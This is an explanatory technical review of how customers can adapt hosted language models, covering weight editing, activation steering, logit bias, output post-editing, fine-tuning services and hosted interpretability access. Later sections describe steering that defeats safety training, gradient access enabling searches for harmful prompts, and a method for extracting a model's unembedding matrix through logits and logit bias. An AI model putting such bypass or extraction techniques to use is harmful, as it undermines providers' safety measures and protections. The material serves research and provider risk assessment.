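AlphaEdit is the best defence of weight editing. It restricts the change to input directions that a sample of existing text hardly uses. The edit therefore barely shifts the hidden state for ordinary inputs, so c is close to zero and the weak directions have little to magnify. After 100 edits, the model's reasoning accuracy stayed close to the original's and rose slightly on some tests, so changing weights many times doesn't have to destroy reasoning. Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis and say that their results don't rule out weight editing altogether. Weight edits also add nothing to inference time,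 while SCR has to retrieve text and process a longer prompt for every request.

An edit that preserves the model's general ability can still fail when the model has to reason from the new fact. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 69.5% of the edited questions but correctly answered only 8.6% of those that required reasoning from the new fact. In reasoning models, an edit can produce the right next word, but the model can then reason its way back to the old fact. This matters for a support assistant, which has to work out whether a customer has missed a new refund deadline as well as state it.

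Activation edits don't solve this problem either. GRACE, which replaces hidden states when it recognises an edited question, scored 4.0% on reasoning from the new facts, slightly below the unedited model.

### Eight criteria

Ostermann and colleagues compare adaptation methods more broadly, rating each as plus, minus or zero on eight criteria. A plus means that studies commonly demonstrate the property, and a minus means that they regularly report a limitation or drawback. A zero can mean mixed evidence, too little research or strong dependence on the task.

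| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Simple steering vectors | Trained activation edits | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalisation | 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity (few side effects) | 0 | − | 0 | + | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | + | − | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Composability | + | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
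| Usability | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + | + |

The ratings summarise earlier papers, and Ostermann and colleagues call them indicative. Newer results cast doubt on two of the pluses for simple steering vectors. One is the plus for reliability, which applies to inputs similar to those used to make the vector. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that contrastive activation addition shifts behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. They trace this to directions in which a tiny change to the vector causes large, erratic changes in behaviour. Steering along those directions reversed the intended effect on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the model and task.

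Steering's plus for specificity relies partly on a drop of only 2–4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But Raj used MMLU to choose safe settings and still found the 10-point loss in maths. LoRA's zero for specificity is based on the argument that LoRA adapts a model to whole tasks rather than to fine-grained behaviours, not on a measurement. The two ratings therefore don't establish that steering has fewer side effects than LoRA at the same strength of effect.

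The zero ratings for composability also have different causes. Studies have found that simple vectors sometimes interfere with each other when combined, while hardly anyone has tested combinations of trained activation edits. Targeted weight edits such as ROME, direction removal and Steer2Edit have no ratings at all, although they are the weight edits most similar to steering.

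## Can a prompt do what an activation edit does?

Suppose the API customer has found a working brevity vector on a downloaded copy of the provider's open-weight model, but the provider won't apply it. Whether the customer can get the same result by sending text depends on what the text has to reproduce:

- **The exact hidden states.** Given the new prompt, the unedited model computes the same numbers as the steered model.
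- **The outputs on given prompts.** For a fixed list of questions, the unedited model gives the same answers as the steered one.
- **The general behaviour.** Answers to new questions get shorter too, though not necessarily in the same words.

The customer only needs the general behaviour. The exact hidden states matter more to researchers who use steering to study how a model works.

Matching outputs can mean matching the exact token probabilities or only the generated text. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) argue in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that two different prompts almost never give exactly the same token probabilities. Matching the text is easier, because software that always picks the most likely token will pick it whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9.

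### Why steered states have no prompt

A model maps each prompt to hidden states. The number of prompts is finite, because the vocabulary and the context length are both limited. Hidden states are lists of real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible states, and no prompt can produce more than a tiny fraction of them. This doesn't prove that prompts can't do what steering does, because steering might produce a state that some prompt also produces.

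A toy model shows why this is unlikely. It has two tokens, a and b, and each hidden state is a single number. The first token's state is 2 for a and 3 for b. For a second token, the model multiplies that token's number by 1 plus the square of the previous state. The six possible prompts end in these states:

| Prompt | a | b | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |

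Adding 0.7 to the state for "a" gives 2.7, which no prompt produces. Adding 1 instead gives 3, which is the state for "b". But steering also adds 1 at the next token. If that token is "a", its state becomes 2 × (1 + 9) + 1 = 21, while the unedited model can only reach 20 or 30 after "b".

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a similar result for transformers. It builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which proved that different prompts give different hidden states at the last token, with probability 1 over the random initial weights. The 2025 proof assumes smooth activation functions, such as GELU, and a finite number of training steps.

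For a steered prompt s and a candidate prompt s′, Mishra and colleagues define

g = ‖h(s′) − (h̃(s) + v)‖²,

where h(s′) is the unedited model's state for s′, h̃(s) is the state for s just before the software adds the steering vector at that token, and v is the vector. The two prompts collide if g is zero. The argument then has four steps:

1. As a function of the weights, g is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, which has no area.
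2. To rule out "zero everywhere", it is enough to find one set of weights for which g isn't zero.
3. Randomly drawn weights then have probability zero of causing a collision. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the same is true for all pairs together.
4. Gradient descent doesn't change this, because its steps can't squeeze a spread-out distribution of weights into a set with no volume.

For a random steering vector, step 2 follows from the earlier theorem, since setting v to zero turns g into the distance between two unedited states. A vector made by subtracting averages is harder to handle because it also depends on the weights, so Mishra and colleagues construct suitable weights by hand for each kind of prompt pair. They also cover a vector chosen to make the edited state equal another prompt's state at one token. In that case, as in the toy model, the states almost surely differ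 again at the next token.

The proof for averaged vectors assumes that the prompts used to make the vector vary in length, and that the prompts in each set don't all have the same token at any position. Mishra and colleagues write that this holds for all practical sets. Taken literally, the assumption fails for chat models, because their templates put the same special tokens at the start of every prompt. But the step that compares final tokens fails only if all the positive prompts end in one token and all the negative prompts end in another.

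### Searching for the missing prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six models and found no two with the same final state. They wrote an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. It tries tokens at the first position until one produces the observed state, keeps that token and moves on to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long.

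Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on small versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, with two steering vectors per model and ten prompts per vector. It recovered the prompts from unedited states but failed at the first token every time with steered states. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position, they usually got back the original prompt, which produced unsteered answers.

SipIt only considers prompts of the same length as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tried longer ones that included examples of the steered behaviour. With enough examples, these prompts changed the Llama model's answers in the same direction as steering, but they moved its hidden states further from the steered ones. In another test, the model copied a steered answer word for word from its prompt and its hidden states still didn't match the steered ones, so identical text can come from different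 internal states.

### Near matches and rounding

The theorem rules out only exact matches. In the toy model, no prompt produces the steered state of 21, but "ba" produces 20. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close a prompt can get. Exact equality is also too strict a standard for real servers, where running the same prompt in a different batch can slightly change the hidden states, so the researchers had to accept near matches in their own tests.

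Real models also round their numbers. In the company's model, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than possible states, so some of those prompts must share a final state. The proof therefore no longer rules out a prompt that produces a given steered state, though such a prompt may not exist, or nobody may be able to find it.

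Such collisions are rare in practice. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found none among the sampled prompts at full precision or with 8-bit activations, and a few with 4-bit activations. Mishra and colleagues repeated their tests on a 4-bit Llama model and still found no match for the steered states.

### Internal access and text-only risk

Safety researchers sometimes steer a model into unsafe behaviour and conclude that its safety training is fragile. Mishra and colleagues warn that this doesn't show a user could do the same with text, because the steered model may be in a state that no text can produce. In one of their comparisons, a simple text attack never succeeded against a version of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training, while steering succeeded in 91% of cases.

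Neither the comparison nor the theorem shows that the model is safe from text attacks. The comparison used only one of many such attacks. Mishra and colleagues go too far when they write that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, because they proved this only for hidden states.

They recommend that evaluators report the two risks separately. For an open-weight model, a failure under steering is a direct risk, because anyone who downloads the model can steer it. For a model available only through an API, the same failure is a reason to test more thoroughly with text. A model that passes a steering test may still be vulnerable to a text attack, since the attack may work in a different way.

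### A suffix that imitates a vector

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) looked for text that has the same effect as a steering vector. The main experiment used a vector that makes a model answer English questions in German. It was a difference-of-averages vector built from German and English questions and answers.

Akar added the vector at the chat-template tokens between the question and the answer, and recorded the resulting hidden states in four layers. Akar then searched for a 20-token suffix to the question that brought the unedited model's hidden states as close as possible to the recorded ones. The table shows how often the models answered in German, with a separate suffix for each of 30 questions and with a single suffix trained on 20 questions and tested on 30 new ones.

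| Model | Separate suffixes | One shared suffix, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.7% | – |

On Gemma, adding the vector at the same tokens produced German answers to 90% of the questions, only one more out of 30 than the separate suffixes did. Akar also measured how the suffixes changed the hidden states and used the average change as a new steering vector, which produced German answers to 80%.

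The German suffix's success rate varied widely across models, although Akar writes that it transfers well. The shared suffix from Llama 3.2 3B worked on 95% of questions in the 1B version. The Qwen3 1.7B suffix worked on 95% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 60% in Qwen3 4B. The Gemma 2 2B suffix worked on 65% in an older Gemma of similar size and only 5% in Gemma 2 9B. When another language model rewrote the Gemma suffix as readable text halfway through the search, the resulting suffix worked on 83% in the older model and 100% in the 9B model. Each transfer was between models in the same family.

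A customer can use a suffix with only black-box access, but finding one requires white-box access to some model because the search uses hidden states and gradients. If the target model is closed, the customer would have to search on a different model and hope that the suffix transfers.

German is also an easy target, because anybody can ask a model to answer in German. Akar doesn't report how often that instruction works by itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the search adds anything for the customer. Text did closely match the vector's behaviour in this experiment, but the only other behaviour in the thesis, a safety-related one, was harder to match.

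Hu and colleagues recovered readable prompts from a model's outputs alone. They told a model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers, then searched for a system prompt that made those sequences as likely as possible. Of the 20 prompts they found, 18 named the right animal. With the recovered prompts, the model chose that animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the original prompt and 5% with the default one. The method was less reliable when a steering vector had created the preference, and it also needs gradients.

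### How both results can be true

A state that no prompt can produce may still lead to an answer that many prompts produce. Suppose the toy model ends its answer whenever the state is above 18. No prompt produces the steered state of 21, but that state ends the answer, just as the state of 20 from the prompt "ba" does. In a real model, too, a large range of final states leads to the same token.

The upper layers may also pull unusual states back towards ordinary ones. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes regions of hidden-state space, called basins, in which the next few layers push nearby states closer together. In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek text fall into separate basins.

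The researchers added an English-to-Chinese vector to the hidden states of English text at layer 16. The most likely next token was then Chinese 59% of the time, clearly non-Chinese 17% of the time, and otherwise neutral, such as punctuation. If steering works by moving a state into the Chinese basin, reaching the basin should matter more than the exact position within it. They therefore chose the strength for each token so that the state landed at the bottom of the basin. On web text, this produced Chinese tokens 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The gain is small but supports the explanation. A steered English state and an ordinary Chinese one can lie in the same basin and both lead to Chinese text, even though no prompt produces the steered state.

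*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two ways of steering a model's activations on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line took the model far from its natural behaviour, while steering along a curve fitted to the unedited model's activations gave outputs more like that model's own. A strong straight-line edit may therefore produce outputs that are hard to get from any prompt.

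### Making an edit imitate a prompt

In principle, an activation edit can always do exactly what a prompt does. The edit is the difference between the model's hidden states with and without the prompt, measured on the same answer. This difference is a different vector for every token and every request, so the practical question is whether something simpler can replace it.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that changing one existing token can sometimes have exactly the same effect on an attention head as adding a prompt token. Suppose the last token of a question has weight 1 and value 2, and the prompt token would have weight 3 and value 6. Together they would add 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20 to the weighted sum and 4 to the total weight. Giving the last token weight 4 and value 5 instead adds the same amounts without the prompt token.

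This match holds at one layer and only for some later tokens, because each token attends to the earlier ones differently. Errors tended to grow with prompt length and with the number of edited tokens, and Zhu and Zhu say they haven't shown that the whole model behaves the same way when it writes freely. But in tests on four models and five tasks, steering only the last prompt token often kept most of the effect of steering the whole answer, and did less damage to general ability.

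In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) train activation edits to imitate prompts. They found that a prompt changes the hidden states of some tokens strongly and barely affects others, whereas a plain steering vector pushes every token equally. Their edit, called prompt steering replacement (PSR), sets the strength for each token from its hidden state h:

h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z.

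Here z is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and w and b are learned. If b is −1, a token with w·h = 3 gets a strength of 2α, and one with w·h = 0.5 gets none. Because the strength is cut off at zero, the company couldn't merge the edit into its weights as it could a constant vector.

To train PSR, the researchers had a model answer questions with a steering prompt and kept the answers that showed the desired trait. They then adjusted the edit to bring the model's hidden states without the prompt as close as possible to its hidden states with the prompt. The table shows how strongly three personality traits, including sycophancy, appeared in the answers, on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers tuned each edit so that the edited model's answers were as coherent as the prompted model's.

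| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

PSR at every layer beat prompting on all three models. Constant vectors trained in the same way did almost as well when they acted at every layer, so varying the strength by token isn't the main reason for PSR's advantage. On AxBench, where prompting had scored highest overall, PSR at every layer scored 0.87 against prompting's 0.73 on Gemma 2 2B, and 1.12 against 1.08 on the 9B model. On the 2B model, though, its answers were noticeably less relevant to the question.

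Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely the edits reproduced the prompt's hidden states. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, PSR applied at every layer matched those states more closely from layer 10 onwards than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did.

The edits were less successful with formatting instructions. Gemma 2 9B followed 71.9% of them with the best PSR version, compared with 85.7% with prompting. Some of these instructions contain a detail that varies between requests, such as the number of sections to write, and a single trained vector can't express it. Adding a one-layer PSR edit to the prompt raised the score to 93.1%.

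## What can a customer change in a model that someone else hosts?

An API customer can change the input text, the output text, and any settings the provider exposes. Customers depend more on the provider to allow and maintain changes that are closer to the model's internals.

| Access | What the customer sends | What changes | Who holds the edit | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in | Instructions or facts | The prompt | Customer | Customer |
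| Text out | Nothing extra | The finished answer | Customer | Customer |
| Token settings | A bias for chosen tokens | The logits | Customer | Customer, or provider by dropping the setting |
| Full logits | Its own choice of each token | Which token comes next | Customer | Customer, or provider by no longer returning logits |
| Fine-tuning service | Training examples | The stored weights | Provider | Either |
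| Hosted internals | A vector or code | The hidden states | Customer, though the host has to run it | Either |

### Instructions and facts in the prompt

A prompt takes effect with the next request, and the customer can delete it at any time. Prompting also had the highest overall score on AxBench, and putting retrieved facts in the prompt beat every weight edit that Ren and colleagues tested.

A customer can keep a prompt but can't stop the provider from retiring the model it was written for. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give only two weeks for a preview. An instruction that produced answers of the right length on the old model needs testing again on the new one. A provider can also stop storing customers' prompts. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its reusable prompt objects and told developers to move the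 text into their own code.

The provider also receives every fact in the prompt, which matters if one of them is, say, a refund policy that the customer hasn't announced yet.

### Rewriting the answer afterwards

*Knowledge Editing on Black-box Large Language Models* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes postEdit, a system that keeps new facts away from the provider by correcting the hosted model's answer after it arrives. The customer's side stores the facts. For each question, postEdit retrieves the most similar stored fact and passes it to a second model, the post-editor, along with the question and the hosted model's answer. The post-editor either rewrites the affected words or outputs a marker that means "keep the answer as it is". If the answer gives a customer 30 days to return a product but the stored fact is 14 days, the post-editor can change 30 to 14 and leave the rest alone.

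The post-editor was a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. To train it, the researchers collected ChatGPT's answers to questions about changed facts and had GPT-4 correct them. They discarded corrections that failed automatic checks. They also included questions that the changed facts didn't affect, so that the post-editor would learn when to leave an answer unchanged.

The table compares postEdit with three alternatives on CounterFact, a benchmark of invented changes to facts. ChatGPT is the hosted model, and all scores are out of 100. The simplest alternative puts the new fact in the prompt. IKE adds worked examples that show when to use the fact and when to ignore it. SERAC sends affected questions to a separate model that the customer has trained.

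| Method | New fact used in reworded questions | Old fact kept in similar questions about other subjects | Original wording kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in the prompt | 86.7 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| IKE | 85.8 | 85.4 | 24.1 |
| SERAC | 87.4 | 96.1 | 35.7 |
| postEdit | 94.7 | 99.4 | 88.7 |

The middle column shows the main weakness of putting a bare fact in the prompt: the model also applies it to subjects it doesn't concern. The last column measures how much of the original answer's wording survives, apart from the fact itself. This measure favours postEdit, because postEdit is the only method that starts from the original answer. On a stricter test of meaning, SERAC scored slightly higher than postEdit on the directly edited questions (94.6 against 92.5).

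postEdit requires the customer to run a 7-billion-parameter model of its own, which removes one of the main reasons for using an API. The user also has to wait for the whole answer before the correction can start. And the benchmark doesn't test answers that reason from the old fact. If the hosted model spends three paragraphs explaining why day 20 is within the deadline, changing one number won't repair the answer.

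The customer could use the same approach to shorten answers, with a small local model that trims each one, but would still have to pay for the long answer and wait for it.

### Settings that act on the output

The API may already have a setting for the customer's problem. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, lists a verbosity setting with the values low, medium and high. The page doesn't explain how the setting works inside the model. A separate token limit also shortens answers, but it cuts them off instead of making them concise.

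With the more general logit-bias setting, the customer sends a list of tokens, each with a number from −100 to 100, and the server adds that number to the token's logit at every step. A bias of 1 multiplies the token's odds by e, or about 2.7, which would raise the end token's probability from 2% to 5.3%. A bias of −100 effectively bans a token, and a bias of 100 effectively forces it.

This setting can reproduce one kind of activation edit exactly. If the host added a steering vector v to the final hidden state h, just before the unembedding matrix U, the logits would be

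U(h + v) = Uh + Uv.

The term Uv is the same at every token position, so a customer who knew U could send it as a logit bias and get the same result. But most steering vectors act in the middle of the model, where later layers can combine them with the rest of the text. A logit bias is applied after all the layers, so it raises or lowers the scores of the same tokens by the same amount, whatever the text is about.

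### Learning a logit bias

Choosing biases by hand works for a few tokens. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, learn one for every token in the vocabulary. They have the model answer a set of training questions, give each answer a reward, and sample positions from the answers at random. For each token y, they then compute

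Z(y) = (1/M) · Σ exp(r/τ) / π(y),

where M is the number of sampled positions and the sum covers those where y appears. Here r is the answer's reward, τ controls how much the reward counts, and π(y) is the probability that the model gave y at that position. The token's bias is log(α + Z(y)) minus the average of this quantity over the vocabulary. The constant α keeps weak evidence from producing large biases.

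When the reward is accuracy, exp(r/τ) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model answers 30% of questions correctly. A token with a probability of 5% appears at 50 of 1,000 sampled positions, and 20 of those are in correct answers. Its Z is then 20/(0.05 × 1,000) = 0.4, whereas a token unrelated to correctness would have an average Z of 0.3. With α = 0.1, the first token's bias is larger than the second's by log(0.5/0.4), so its odds relative to the second rise by 25%.

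Dividing by π(y) stops common tokens from getting a large bias just because they are common, but it makes the biases for rare tokens unreliable. A token with a probability of 0.01% that happens to appear once, in a correct answer, gets a Z of 10, which raises its odds 25-fold. Cohen and colleagues found several such accidents in their learned vectors, though most were harmless because the model hardly ever gives those tokens much probability.

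The method needs only answers, rewards and the probability of each token the model chose, so it works without access to gradients or hidden states. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1% on the MATH benchmark and from 22.2% to 28.9% on GPQA, though the GPQA gain is only three more correct answers out of 45. A LoRA adapter trained with reinforcement learning did better overall.

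The learned vector seems to help mainly by stopping the model from generating irrelevant text. It makes an end-of-text marker more likely, and makes words such as "Question", "Lesson" and "Explanation", which often begin a new exercise or a lecture, less likely. It can't specify which theorem to use, because it is the same at every step of every problem.

Cohen and colleagues also trained vectors to shorten answers, which is what the customer needs. They kept only settings that preserved accuracy on a validation set. The table shows the average answer length on MATH, in tokens.

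| Model | Unedited | Logit bias | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 315.8 | 299.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 941.0 | 864.2 | 466.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,018.1 | 1,017.6 | 275.9 |

The logit bias shortened answers by 5% and 8% on two models and had no effect on the third. The adapter shortened them much more, but Gemma's answers averaged only 5.5 tokens because it had stopped showing any working, which most customers wouldn't want.

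The researchers also prove a lower bound on the gain, but it is too loose to be useful here, so the experiments are better evidence. For answers of up to 2,048 tokens and a model with 30% accuracy, the bound guarantees a gain of at most 0.21 − 16ε, where ε measures how far the ideal correction is from a fixed vector, counting all the tokens in the vocabulary together. This is positive only if ε is below about 0.013 at every step.

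### Which APIs allow it

Cohen and colleagues tested open models through vLLM, not a commercial API. A full vector for Llama has about 128,000 entries, and sending it as text would add roughly 2 MB to every request. Only about 1,700 entries stand out, so a customer could try sending just those, but nobody has shown that this would preserve the gain.

The settings a customer can use also depend on the model. OpenAI returns log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but it warns on its reference page that newer reasoning models, which write out working before they answer, may not support every setting. In July 2025, Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, listed both log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported with reasoning models.

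Users report the same restriction on OpenAI's own service. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on its developer forum, a user posted the error message that GPT-5 models return in response to log-probability requests. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported getting log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, but not when the request also required a fixed output format.

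According to OpenAI, developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If token-level control still requires switching reasoning off, as it did in the GPT-5 series, customers can't get it at all on the last two models.

### Methods that need logits at every step

A logit bias is fixed before the answer starts. Other methods choose a new correction at each step, which requires seeing the logits first.

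*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses word statistics to adjust a model's logits. Its method, SWAI, takes two sets of texts, such as easy and advanced ones, and scores each token by how much more common it is in one set than in the other. A token that appears 30 times per million in advanced texts and 5 times per million elsewhere gets a raw score of about log 6. SWAI divides this score by its standard error so that rare tokens don't dominate. At each step, it adds a constant to the logits of the highest-scoring tokens among the model's most likely candidates. A high-scoring word that makes no sense in the sentence isn't among those candidates, so its logit isn't raised.

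GPT-4o judged whether the results had the intended reading level. With Llama 3.1 8B, 84.5% did, compared with 37.1% for prompting, which is hardly better than guessing among three levels. For politeness, the figures were 77.2% and 56.7%. But these were base models, which have no instruction training and follow prompts poorly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about a hosted chat model, which should follow such an instruction much better.

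SWAI doesn't fit the usual API because the customer has to act after the model calculates the probabilities for the next token but before a token is chosen. If the API returns log-probabilities for the top 20 tokens, the customer could request one token at a time, choose it locally and send back the extended text to get the next one. A 300-token answer would take 300 requests. The API would also have to continue a half-finished answer exactly where it stopped, instead of starting a new message.

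### Combining a local model with a hosted one

*CoSteer* (2026) also adjusts the logits before a token is chosen, but gets its correction from a small model on the customer's device. The aim is to personalise answers without sending personal information to the host. The small model runs twice at each step, once with the private information and once without. The difference between the two outputs shows which tokens the information makes more or less likely, and the device applies that difference to the large model's logits.

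Suppose the large model gives "Hi" a probability of 0.6 and "Dear" 0.3. With the user's profile, the small model's probability for "Hi" falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and its probability for "Dear" rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Applying the same halving and doubling to the large model's probabilities gives combined scores of 0.3 for "Hi" and 0.6 for "Dear". The lightweight version makes this adjustment once, while the full version repeats it 20 times, with a penalty for moving too far from the large model's own prediction.

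The host has to return the model's logits for the whole vocabulary at every step and accept the customer's choice of token. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the logits take up 256 KB per token at 16 bits per number. The customer would have to download 77 MB for a 300-token answer, which is about a kilobyte of text.

The table shows speeds and the quality of personalised text for a 7-billion-parameter hosted model and a 1.5-billion-parameter local one. ROUGE-L measures how closely a text matches what the user actually wrote.

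| Method | Tokens per second | ROUGE-L, paper abstracts | ROUGE-L, product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model alone | 23.88 | 20.53 | 14.04 |
| Adaptive CoSteer | 20.65 | 22.04 | 14.22 |
| Lightweight CoSteer | 13.73 | 21.86 | 14.80 |
| Full CoSteer | 9.44 | 23.61 | 15.92 |

The full version spends about 40 milliseconds per token on the network, 40 on the hosted model and 25 on the adjustments. The local model adds almost no time because it runs while the device waits for the host. The adaptive version stops making adjustments once the hosted model has been confident for several tokens in a row, and the hosted model finishes the answer without them. This version is only 14% slower than the hosted model alone, but it keeps about half of the improvement on abstracts and a tenth on reviews.

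In *CoSteer*, the user's profile never leaves the device, but the host receives every token of the answer because it needs them to compute the next one. The paper describes this as a strict privacy boundary, since the profile itself stays local. If the user asks for an invitation and the local model steers the text towards a wedding anniversary, the host sees the anniversary. *CoSteer* suggests an optional filter that removes personal details before the device sends tokens.

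If a preference isn't private, putting it in the hosted model's prompt works better than using CoSteer. When the preference was for concise answers, a reward model scored the hosted model 0.704 with neither method, 0.740 with CoSteer and 0.769 with the preference in the prompt. The customer in the running example has no reason to hide that it wants short answers.

The same arithmetic could transfer the effect of an activation edit. For example, the customer could run its small model with and without a brevity vector and apply the difference to the hosted model. *CoSteer* didn't test this.

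### Fine-tuning services

A customer can buy weight edits through a fine-tuning service. To get shorter answers, for example, the customer uploads samples of them, the provider trains the model on those samples, and the customer gets the name of a new model to call. Because the provider usually keeps the weights, the customer can't merge the edit with another or move it elsewhere.

It also can't keep the edit running if the provider withdraws the service, which is what OpenAI is doing. An email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* describes the company as "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform". The shutdown has three stages:

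- Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model can't start.
- Since 2 July, organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days can't start new jobs either.
- From 6 January 2027, nobody can start new jobs through the self-serve platform.

Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI shuts down the models they came from. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have eight days to use the fine-tuned model. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but the customer won't be able to repeat the fine-tuning on it. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

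The examples are worth keeping because the customer could use them to train a LoRA adapter for an open-weight model, then look for a host that will load it. The customer would then hold the adapter file and could take it to any other host that runs the same model.

### Hosted access to hidden states

Some hosts let outsiders change a model's hidden states. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research project funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs large open models for this purpose. Researchers use it through a software library called NNsight. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes the library as an extension of PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks.

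A researcher writes code as if the model were on their own computer, for example to add a vector at layer 40 and save the hidden states at layer 41. NNsight turns these steps into an "intervention graph" and sends it to NDIF, which runs them on a model it has already loaded and that many researchers can share. According to the project page, also titled *NNsight and NDIF*, researchers can access activations, gradients and model parameters.

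The models listed on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) page *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* include Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20B and GPT-J 6B. Anyone can download these models, but NDIF saves users from needing the hardware to run them. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB, so the weights alone would need at least eleven 80 GB GPUs, not counting memory for the KV cache.

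The API customer could use a service such as NDIF to find a brevity vector for an open-weight model without buying GPUs. But NDIF is meant for research, not for continuously serving a company's customers.

### Why a host might refuse

Providers of closed models have more to lose. One risk is misuse, since steering can get past safety training that stops a simple text attack, as in Mishra and colleagues' comparison. Steering vectors are also harder to screen than prompts, because a provider can't tell what a list of 4,096 numbers will do without trying it, and a vector that is harmless at one strength may be harmful at another. The provider could still check the answers before sending them. The harm from releasing gradients would be harder to contain, because an attacker could use them to search for harmful prompts that also work on other people's accounts through the ordinary API.

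Exposing the logits also risks theft. Each list of logits has 128,000 numbers, but it is the unembedding matrix times the final hidden state, so all the lists lie in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A customer who collects about 5,000 lists can work out the model's hidden size and recover the unembedding matrix, up to an unknown change of coordinates. In the 8-billion-parameter model, that matrix holds about 7% of the weights.

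This is still possible, but slower, when the API returns probabilities for only the top 20 tokens. If those probabilities include the customer's logit bias, the customer can push different tokens into the top 20 until it has seen them all. That takes about 6,700 requests per position. Providers therefore have a reason not to offer logit bias and token probabilities together.

Hidden states would reveal more, and they would also be good data for training a copy of the model. An interface that returns parameters, as NNsight can, would let users download a closed model piece by piece. A provider would have to block access to parameters and limit how many hidden states each user can collect.

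Speed is a weaker objection to steering with plain vectors, which slows inference by about 1% when the host builds it into the CUDA graph. The host also has to keep differently steered requests from sharing a cache. Running customers' own code is a bigger problem because it can slow down or interfere with everyone else's requests.

### The case for opening access

In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) argue that whoever learns to understand AI systems will lead the field, and that American companies are holding their own country back by blocking the access this requires. They present NDIF as a secure way to provide that access. Bau is one of the people behind NDIF, so he has an interest in the argument. NDIF's experience with open models shows that shared access works technically, but not that it would protect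 a closed model's secrets.

*NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes a service that would let researchers send code to a model with a trillion parameters, change its hidden states and get gradients back "without taking custody of the weights". Researchers couldn't simply copy the file, but they could still learn a lot about the model from the results, so the limits on what the service returns would matter more than where the weights are.

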